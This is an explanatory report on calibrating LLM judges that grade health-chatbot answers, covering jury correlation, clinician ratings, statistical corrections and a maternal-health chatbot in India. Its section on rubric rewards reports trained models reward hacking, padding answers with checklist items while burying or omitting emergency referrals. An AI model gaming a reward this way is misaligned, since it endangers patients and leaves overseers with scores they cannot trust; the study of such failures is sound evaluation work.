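| Judge | Sensitivity before and after training | Specificity before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 78.4%, 84.8% | 80.7%, 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5%, 79.2% | 86.1%, 90.6% |

GPT-4o Mini's sensitivity and specificity both improved, which a change of threshold can't explain. GPT-4o's specificity rose but its sensitivity fell, as happens when a judge becomes more lenient. Its F1 on the four risk levels rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, but it would now miss 208 of every 1,000 unsafe texts instead of 165. A hospital that looked only at F1 could choose the version that misses more unsafe texts.

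Longer prompts can shift a judge's threshold considerably. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs, which were 96.5% accurate on average. The leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy stayed about the same.

The drop in average error in Krolik and colleagues' study could have a similar cause. If the first prompt made the judge a point too harsh on most answers, examples and guidelines could have corrected that without helping it find the bad ones. The average error doesn't show whether the judge got better at finding them.

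### Why do juries help so little?

A jury averages the scores of several judges so that their individual errors partly cancel out. If each of *k* judges has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then the variance of the jury's average is:

variance = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ k)

Five independent judges (r = 0) would cut the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. With r = 0.6, the variance is s² × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5), or 68% of a single judge's. Five such judges therefore reduce the variance about as much as one and a half independent judges would (1 ÷ 0.68). Adding more judges at this correlation can't bring the variance below 60% of a single judge's.

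A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic for current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on a safety test. Although the three models come from different companies, together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. On the safety test, their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' individual average of 71%.

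*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a larger jury. Nine models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. On one set of questions, the jury was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. On another set, the models were wrong about 9% of the time even when all nine agreed.

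Neither study used medical questions, but Aali and colleagues also combined their trained judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini together had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 81.5%. The pair caught a few more unsafe texts than GPT-4o Mini alone but also raised a few more false alarms, so combining the judges may mainly have lowered the threshold for flagging a text as unsafe.

The formula also covers only errors that vary between judges. Suppose every judge scores half a point too high and also has errors that vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With r = 0.6, the typical error (root mean square) is 0.78 points for one judge, 0.70 for a jury of five and 0.68 for an unlimited jury. Adding judges does not reduce the half-point bias they share. If all the judges overlook cholestasis, adding another that overlooks it only makes the verdict look more certain.

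Some juries have done well, including the one that checked clinical summaries for particular facts. Genovese and colleagues describe a jury of small models that agreed with humans more than GPT-4 did on general-knowledge questions, and cost less. But in the study of patient-record summaries, the best single judges outperformed the juries, and in Rwanda the best jury matched the clinicians on only one more criterion than Claude alone did. A developer should compare a jury with its best member rather than its average one.

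### What happens when the score becomes a reward?

Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The chatbot can therefore learn to exploit any weakness in the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions this way, with a reward based on the total points across all criteria. It then tested the model on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed list for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on consensus criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The training did not use the consensus criteria.

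| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria. In another case, it mentioned calling 911 only after more than 2,000 characters.

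The reward helps explain why. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than rewording an answer changed it. The model could therefore gain more by mentioning extra topics than by getting the main decision right, as in the chest-pain example.

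Limiting answer length barely helped, so length was not the root cause. Grouping the criteria helped more. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. But appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's, partly because the points for different groups are added together.

In the chest-pain list, for example, the criteria for calling an ambulance and for not advising her to wait might form one group worth 15 points, and the five explanatory criteria might form other groups worth 23 in total. The long, dangerous answer would still win by 23 points to 15, unless the explanatory groups also lost their points when an answer delayed urgent care.

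A stronger judge doesn't solve this problem either, though it reduces it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the medical models had newly learned to satisfy. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

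Yet the model trained with the stronger judge got worse in other ways. The three checking models picked its answers over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

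Other results are more favourable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models with a reward that selects the criteria relevant to each question. The models improved on HealthBench's difficult conversations and on CSEDB, a separate medical test with a different kind of rubric. Zhang and colleagues report that training with *RubricsTree* raised the HealthBench score of a very small Qwen model by 67%. These gains on new tests suggest that the models learned more than how to satisfy one list of criteria. But the scores came from rubrics, and rubric scores also rose in the two less favourable studies.

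The evidence of harm has its own weaknesses. LLMs judged the answers in both studies, and without a rubric they may have preferences that clinicians don't share. The trained models were also small. Clinicians could resolve this by comparing answers from before and after training, blind to which were which.

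## How is a judge calibrated against clinician ratings?

To calibrate a judge, a health service has clinicians rate a sample of the chatbot's answers and compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. The service can then revise the judge's prompt or threshold, correct the rates the judge reports, or stop using the judge for criteria it grades badly.

Suppose a service in Kenya runs a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in English and Swahili. It could calibrate an LLM judge in eight steps:

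1. Recruit clinicians who know the setting. Local midwives and doctors know which drugs the pharmacies stock and how far away the hospital is. Some should read Swahili, and some should come from outside the team that built the chatbot.
2. Write the criteria with them, including examples of passing and failing answers and a threshold for referral. The clinicians then try the criteria on a few answers. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot studies in which physicians had to explain their ratings when they disagreed widely with the others.
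3. Sample routine and high-risk answers. A random sample shows how common unsafe answers are but may include few about bleeding or severe headaches, so the service adds more of those.
4. Have at least two clinicians rate each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. The service should save these first ratings, which the Rwandan researchers did not do.
5. Settle disagreements with a third clinician or a current guideline. Answers that remain in dispute should keep that label, because either verdict on them may be reasonable.
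6. Revise the judge on one set of answers and test it on another. All answers to the same question belong in the same set. If the service revises the judge again after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.
7. Report the results for each criterion and each language.
8. Repeat the work when the chatbot, the judge or a guideline changes.

The extra high-risk answers from step 3 will distort the overall rate of unsafe answers unless the service reweights them. Suppose 5% of all answers concern high-risk symptoms, and clinicians find 20 unsafe answers among 200 high-risk ones (10%) and 3 among 300 others (1%). Pooling the two groups gives 23 of 500, or 4.6%. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%.

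The sample also needs hard cases. A study of chatbots for psychotherapy, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), gave its clinicians both clear-cut and ambiguous comparisons so that the judge could not score well just by getting the easy ones right.

### What should clinicians be asked?

Clinicians can quickly choose the better of two answers, but their choice doesn't show whether either answer is safe. The largest study of this problem uses MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also score each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, and a score of −1 or −2 counts as a clinically meaningful failure.

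In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They found that models could be popular with clinicians and still often fail on safety. The full paper, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extends the analysis to 26,804 comparisons and gives results for 12 models, some of which are shown in the table.

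| Model | Place in clinicians' preferences | Ratings that marked a harmlessness failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1st | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3rd | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4th | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11th | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12th | 15.7% |

Across all 12 models, the preference scores and failure rates in the paper's table are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06. The paper's chart gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table. But the models did not all answer the same questions, so the table can't show which model is safest. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, a task on which about 90% of answers failed for accuracy or harmlessness.

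The better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When a clinician gave two answers different scores for harmlessness, the preferred answer was the safer one 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety and emphasise that the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, but most of those were ties on harmlessness.

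Tied answers are still a problem for calibration because the clinician picks a winner whether both are safe or both are dangerous. A chatbot could therefore win most of its comparisons with dangerous answers, if its competitors' answers were slightly more dangerous.

Clinicians' preferences also reflected more than safety. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness can matter for safety, as in the answer that left out cholestasis, though Elhassan and colleagues call all three surface features.

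A judge can predict preferences fairly well while barely distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) tested an automated version of MOOVE against 204 clinicians. The judge's kappa was 0.23, higher than that of about 40% of the clinicians, who averaged 0.32. The clinicians rated the chosen answer 0.76 points higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, while the judge rated it only 0.03 points higher. The judge's differences were smaller than the clinicians' on every criterion, and smallest on harmlessness and fairness.

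To calibrate a safety judge, the service should ask clinicians whether each answer is safe for the particular patient, how serious the harm could be, and which sentence or omission could cause it. Clinicians also need a "cannot judge" option. Severity ratings let the service treat a missed haemorrhage as worse than a missing diet tip. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies they examined had tested whether judges grade severity correctly.

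### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

Afrasyab found that ordinary samples may contain too few unsafe answers to measure a judge's sensitivity. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 9,217 physician scores, warns that scores can cluster at the high end when an AI system performs well.

Researchers can create unsafe examples instead. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight judges graded the originals and the copies separately.

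Her main measure is the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of matching originals that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 even though they flagged more than half of all records. When they also saw the agent's actions and the hospital system's replies, they scored about 0.75 and flagged 6% to 8% of the correct records.

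The same design would work for omissions. A researcher could take an approved answer about itching in pregnancy, delete the advice to go to hospital for tests, and check whether the judge flags the shortened answer but not the original.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so a judge's sensitivity to them may not hold for real answers. Ghafouri's set also contained only 12 errors of the highest severity, and no clinician had reviewed the severity levels.

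Clinicians should also check the answers that are assumed to be correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a test on general documents, reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they did not contain the planted error. None of the flags was a false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained a different error.

### Why isn't it enough to review flagged answers?

Suppose the Kenyan chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month and the judge flags 300. Clinicians read all 300 and find that 205 are unsafe. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore correct, but the clinicians can't tell how many unsafe answers the judge missed because they didn't read the other 9,700.

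To find out, the clinicians also read a random tenth of the 9,700 answers that the judge passed.

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 300 | 9,700 |
| Read by clinicians | 300 | 970 |
| Found to be unsafe | 205 | 31 |
| Estimated unsafe in total | 205 | 310 |

The 31 unsafe answers stand for about 310, so the judge caught 205 of about 515, a sensitivity of 40%. Allowing for chance in the sample, its sensitivity is probably between 32% and 49%. If the service forgot to scale up the 31, it would calculate 205 ÷ 236 and report a sensitivity of 87%.

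Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. The paper's simulations show that the usual statistical corrections don't work well when researchers have found only a few missed cases. The sample of passed answers must therefore be large enough to contain some of the judge's misses.

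### Why do rare harms need large samples?

A chatbot may give unsafe answers even if clinicians find none in a sample. If a proportion *p* of its answers is unsafe, the chance of finding none in *n* random answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the "rule of three" takes 3 ÷ *n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p*.

| Answers reviewed, none unsafe | Highest plausible unsafe rate | Unsafe answers this allows in 10,000 |
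|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took about four minutes to rate a whole answer. At that speed, one clinician would need about 200 hours to rate 3,000 answers.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If only 30 of the service's 300 reviewed answers are in Swahili, the highest plausible rate is 1% overall but 10% for the Swahili answers.

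The rule holds only if reviewers notice every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught at most a third of dangerous errors. At that detection rate, the limit rises to about 9 ÷ *n*, which for 300 answers is 3% instead of 1%.

### Correcting the judge's reported rate

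Once the service knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the share of answers that the judge flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The judge flags some of the unsafe answers and a few of the safe ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

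Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the Kenyan example, the judge flags 3% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99. The true unsafe rate is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.39, or about 5.1%. The raw rate of 3% is too low because the judge misses more unsafe answers than it wrongly flags safe ones.

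Small errors in sensitivity or specificity can change the result considerably. In each row below, the judge flags 3% of answers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 6.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 3.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 2.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0% |

Specificity matters so much here because most answers are safe. If the service estimated a specificity of 0.99 from 3 false alarms among 300 safe answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.971 to 0.998, and the corrected unsafe rate could then be from 0.3% to 7.0%.

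The correction also becomes less stable as the denominator shrinks. Dividing by 0.39 multiplies an error in the flagged rate by about 2.6, while dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by 10. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, and the correction is undefined because the denominator is zero.

With a weak judge, the service may learn more by using its clinicians to estimate the unsafe rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared direct estimation with correcting the judge's estimate, using the same number of human ratings for each. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two general chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs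 about 0.96 for each when 5% of answers are unsafe.

### When does the correction fail on new answers?

The correction still works if the share of unsafe answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. Suppose the service had measured a sensitivity of 0.90 using obvious planted errors, but the judge catches only 40% of real errors. The formula would then convert the 3% flagged rate to 2.2%, less than half the true rate.

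A correction worked out for one chatbot can also mislead when applied to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, distinguished right from wrong answers much better for Qwen than for Gemma.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
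| Known answers | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| One correction applied to both models | −33.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and its confidence interval (−49.3 to −19.4) excluded zero, so it gave no sign that the ranking of the models was uncertain. The last method, explained below, got the direction right but greatly overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before comparing the models. If the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models, he advises researchers to weaken their claims rather than choose the most favourable estimate.

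The same could happen with two health chatbots, for example if one states its mistakes openly and the other's are hard to find in long answers. A judge from the same model family as one of the chatbots may also score it more leniently, as in the German study of medical flashcards.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores for many answers with clinicians' scores for a small random sample. The method estimates the judge's average error by comparing its scores with the clinicians' scores on the sample, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall average.

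Suppose the judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 4.2 out of 5. Clinicians rate 200 of them and give an average of 3.7, while the judge gives the same 200 an average of 4.1. The judge scored these 200 answers 0.4 points too high on average, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 4.2 − 0.4 = 3.8. This is higher than the clinicians' 3.7 because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers were slightly worse than the rest.

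The gain depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. A judge that always scores 0.4 points too high is easy to correct, but one that is sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low adds noise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the gain as an "effective sample size", the number of human ratings that would give an equally precise result without the judge. If clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the judge's errors have one of 0.5, the 200 ratings have an effective sample size of about 500. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the effective sample size is only about 160, and the service would get a more precise result by ignoring the judge.

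A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with the clinicians. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that its guarantee of doing no worse than the clinicians' ratings alone holds only for large samples. With few ratings, researchers can't estimate the right weight reliably. For scores that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between judge and clinicians exceeds 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of clinician ratings. This threshold is about 0.24 for 20 ratings and 0.07 for 200. Mani and colleagues also found that confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when researchers use the same ratings to set the weight and make the estimate.

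The method works for unsafe rates as well as average scores. The table compares three ways of using clinicians' ratings of 1,000 random answers when the true unsafe rate is 5.1% and the judge has the sensitivity and specificity of the Kenyan example. It assumes the judge has graded a very large number of other answers.

| Use of the 1,000 ratings | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
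| Take the clinicians' unsafe rate and ignore the judge | ±1.4 |
| Measure sensitivity and specificity, then correct the flagged rate | ±2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 |

This agrees with the proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large random samples. But adding the judge improves the estimate only slightly over clinician ratings alone, because the judge misses most unsafe answers.

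Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers the service wants to assess. A sample chosen for its dangerous answers would give the wrong average error unless the service reweighted it. The older correction can use such a sample, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on it as on ordinary answers. This makes it more useful when the service has a fixed set of rated answers and wants to correct the judge's results each month.

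Much of the work from 2026 tries to make these methods practical. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating how many human ratings a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat a model's labels as human labels will plan studies that are too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections on five collections of human and judge ratings, giving the corrections only 5% to 40% of the human ratings.

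### Reporting the results and repeating the calibration

A single agreement figure can hide differences between languages. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an LLM judge (GPT-5.4 Mini) and trained annotators graded the same 3,864 rubric items and agreed on 95.4%. Agreement was 96.1% in English and 94.7% in Chinese. In one type of task, they disagreed on 6 of 275 English items and 15 of 275 Chinese items. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, so the judge might do worse on another model's answers.

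For each criterion and language, the service should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the number of unsafe answers they are based on, and whether it has corrected the rates. It should also compare each clinician with the majority of the others, as the psychotherapy researchers did, to show how well a person does the same task. The researchers' judge rarely called a tie, so it often disagreed when most clinicians saw no difference between two answers.

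Changing a judge can suddenly make its results unreliable. MagicSchool, a US company that makes AI tools for teachers, uses LLM judges to look for faults in its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of answers passing the company's accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a supplier had upgraded the judge model, even though the products had not become worse.

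What the service has to redo depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| Judge model or prompt | Run the new judge on the answers that clinicians have already rated |
| Chatbot | Have clinicians rate a random sample of the new answers |
| Guideline | Rewrite the affected criteria and have clinicians rate the affected answers again |
| New language or group of users | Recruit clinicians who know it and collect a new sample |

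MagicSchool also keeps 570 invented answers with severe faults and checks that its judges still flag them after each revision. The company revised its judges because nearly all their flags were false alarms. On a set of test cases, the revisions cut total flags from 4,002 to 88 and raised correct flags from 24 to 43. The judges still flagged all 570 severe cases, but some judges were tested on only 12 of them, too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

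A health service could keep a similar set of missed emergencies, but it should be wary of copying MagicSchool's revisions. MagicSchool told some of its judges to pass an answer if the fault was a matter of judgement. In a pregnancy service, a judge following that instruction could pass an answer that tells a woman with a severe headache to rest at home.

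## How have health services combined LLM judges with clinician review?

Developers of health chatbots have used LLM judges mainly to compare versions of a chatbot or to choose which answers clinicians read. Clinicians have kept the final decision about safety. The first three projects in the table tested a judge, and the last two show other ways of dividing the work.

| Project | What the model checks | What clinicians do |
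|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy chatbot, India | Answers from competing versions, before release | Help write the rules, grade a sample and make the final safety decisions |
| Surgery assistant, Mayo Clinic | Past answers to patients | Grade the same answers to test the judge |
| Sexual well-being chatbot, Flo Health | Answers to users, flagging possible problems | Read the answers that the model passed as well as those it flagged |
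| Cataract surgery chatbot, India | Nothing | Check answers after patients have received them |
| Noora Health's helpline, India | Patients' messages, flagging emergencies | Write the rules and override wrong flags |

### A pregnancy chatbot on WhatsApp

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *MATRI*, gives the fullest account of such a project. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the chatbot with the health technology company Nivi, the non-profit Population Council Institute and the Sitaram Bhartia Institute, a hospital in Delhi.

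Nivi already ran a WhatsApp service that sent women weekly pregnancy advice in English, Hindi and Assamese. The service could only reply from a script, but users could type questions, which gave the team 781 real questions to test a new chatbot on. Many were short, mixed two languages or didn't mention how far along the pregnancy was.

The new chatbot runs on GPT-4 Turbo. A triage program first checks for danger signs such as heavy bleeding. If it finds one, the user receives an expert-written message telling her to seek care. Otherwise, the chatbot retrieves passages from a library of Indian and World Health Organization guidelines and answers from those. It can still escalate at this stage.

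Clinicians and engineers wrote the rules together. The chatbot must not diagnose, prescribe or name drug brands, and it must say when the passages don't answer the question. It also must not speculate about the sex of a fetus. Indian law forbids revealing it because some families abort girls, so a guess that would be harmless in many countries breaks a local safety norm.

The rules for urgency depend on the stage of pregnancy. A severe headache with vision changes counts as a crisis during pregnancy but calls for same-day care after the birth. Some clinicians would object to the rule for after the birth, because preeclampsia can also begin then. A fever of 102°F calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman and counts as a crisis in a newborn.

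To evaluate the chatbot, the team tested the triage and the guideline search separately, had an LLM judge grade answers to all 781 real questions, and asked clinicians to grade a sample.

### How experts' comments changed the rubric

The first rubric had four qualities: correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural appropriateness. Experts who used it kept raising problems in their written comments that fitted none of the four, so the team split the rubric into 13 qualities. These included whether an answer flagged emergencies, used "I don't know" appropriately and left out unnecessary information. A 14th covered the use of retrieved passages. The LLM judge used this second rubric.

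Fourteen qualities were too many, because they overlapped and the team couldn't always tell what a disagreement was about. The third rubric, which only the experts used, has six scales and two sets of categories. One set, on deferral, separates answers that rightly defer and give safe next steps, answers that refuse without useful next steps, and answers that should have sent the user to care but didn't.

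A judge would need to make those distinctions to reward appropriate caution. But the judge in this study never used the third rubric, and none of the paper's tables shows how often the experts chose each category. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the judge could have made those distinctions.

### Why did the first judge disagree with the experts?

The team chose Google's Gemini Pro as the judge so that it would not grade answers from its own model family. Early versions agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time because they penalized "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked India's own guidelines as errors.

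Both faults arose because the judge compared answers with its own medical knowledge. For example, India's national programme gives pregnant women 60 mg of iron a day, while US guidance recommends 27 mg, so a judge trained mainly on American text could mark the Indian dose as a mistake.

Jha and colleagues then gave the judge the guideline passages the chatbot had retrieved and told it to check whether the passages supported each claim. They report that this brought the judge much closer to what the experts wanted, but they give no new percentage to compare with the 68.3%.

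With this remedy, the judge receives only the passages the chatbot found. If the search misses a passage about a danger sign, an answer that omits the sign can look fully supported. The researchers tested the search on 100 invented questions that each needed several passages. The method they chose placed 43% of the relevant passages among its first ten results, and the chatbot used only the first seven.

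The judge also had no passages when it graded versions of the chatbot that didn't use retrieval, so it had to rely on its own knowledge. This makes its comparisons between chatbots with and without retrieval less trustworthy than its comparisons between two chatbots that used retrieval.

### Comparing versions of the chatbot

The judge graded four versions on all 781 questions. The table compares the scores of the two that used retrieval, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

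| Quality | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Flagging emergencies | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Appropriate "I don't know" | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| No unnecessary information | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Completeness | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Answering in the user's language | 1.24 | 1.31 |

The last row reflects a real fault. The experts had written their referral messages only in English, so a woman who described an emergency in Hindi would have received an English reply. The team concluded that it needed the messages in every language.

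Jha and colleagues credit triage with the improvements in the first four rows, but triage can't explain most of them. The final system answered only 17 of the 781 questions with a prewritten message. Even if each of those 17 scores had improved by the maximum of two points, the average would have changed by only 0.04. Either the version the judge graded used the messages much more often, or the two versions also differed in other ways, such as their prompts.

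The team also used the judge to help choose between two programs for ranking guideline passages. The first did better on the invented questions. The judge rated answers produced with the second slightly higher for correctness (1.57 against 1.62) and for flagging emergencies, but lower for grounding in the passages. The researchers chose the second program because, when they read some of the results, they saw that it brought up danger signs more often.

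### Three experts and 59 answers

Three medical professionals with experience in maternal health then graded 59 free-text answers. Eighteen answers had three graders, 25 had two and 16 had one. The researchers compared the professionals' scores with the judge's in two ways.

| Quality | Weighted kappa, judge with experts | Weighted kappa, experts with each other | Judge within half a point of experts | Experts within half a point of each other |
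|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 | 81% | 78% |
| Communication | 0.045 | 0.14 | 74% | 72% |
| Localisation | 0.34 | 0.37 | 87% | 75% |

The judge looks as good as an expert when measured by distance between scores, but worse when measured by kappa, especially on correctness. The experts gave an average of 1.32 for correctness, so most answers scored near the top of the scale. A judge that gave every answer the top mark would often have been within half a point of the experts, but its kappa would have been 0. Kappa is therefore more informative, though it is imprecise with so few answers. For localisation, the kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.09 to 0.60, and one pair had only eight answers in common.

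The experts and the judge also used different rubrics, so the researchers had to match up the qualities. They compared the experts' scores for communication, which covered readability, flow and tone, with the average of the judge's scores for completeness and tone. The judge's separate clarity score seems a closer match, so the kappa of 0.045 may understate how well the judge could grade communication. "Localisation" meant that the answer was in the right language and suited the culture. Marking Indian guidelines as errors would affect correctness instead, so the 0.34 for localisation doesn't show that the judge had stopped doing this.

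The researchers did not compare the judge with the experts on safety. The experts rated safety, but their average ratings showed no serious problem in any of the 59 answers, so the researchers could not test whether the judge would detect one.

Because of these results, the team used the judge to compare versions during development and relied on clinicians for the final safety assessment. A judge with a constant error can still rank two versions, but its scores can't establish that the better one is safe enough to release.

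The clinicians found no serious safety problem in their sample of 59 answers, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%. Some of the 59 answers also came from a version without retrieval, so there is even less evidence about the chatbot that the team meant to release.

The experts found two answers with serious correctness errors. One gave reassurance that was valid only at certain stages of pregnancy, though the user hadn't stated hers. The other said slow fetal growth could be normal without stressing that a clinician should assess it. The experts didn't count either as a safety problem because neither woman needed emergency referral. That seems lenient in the second case, since poor growth raises the risk of stillbirth and a woman who felt reassured might not get a scan.

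### How many emergencies did the chatbot miss?

The partners wrote 150 patient profiles and specified the right response to each. The researchers then turned the profiles into questions. The chatbot caught 78 of the 90 emergencies and raised 9 false alarms among the other 60 cases.

| Correct response | Chatbot escalated | Chatbot answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now (45) | 43 | 2 |
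| Care the same day (45) | 35 | 10 |
| Ordinary answer (60) | 9 | 51 |

Most of the 12 missed cases were less urgent. But a question counted as caught if either the triage program or GPT-4 Turbo escalated it, so both had missed all 12. The team preferred false alarms to missed emergencies, though it also worried about frightening patients and crowding clinics. The earlier escalation formula requires a fixed ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed emergency, but the team did not set one and settled difficult cases by discussion.

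On the 781 real questions, the final system referred four users to emergency care and refused 13 questions as outside its scope. Experts agreed with all four referrals and 11 of the refusals. One of the two questions it wrongly refused was a vague description of pain that could have been a crisis.

Jha and colleagues report "0 false negatives" for emergency escalation, but experts reviewed only the 17 questions that triggered a prewritten message. Their review therefore can't show how many of the other 764 questions were emergencies.

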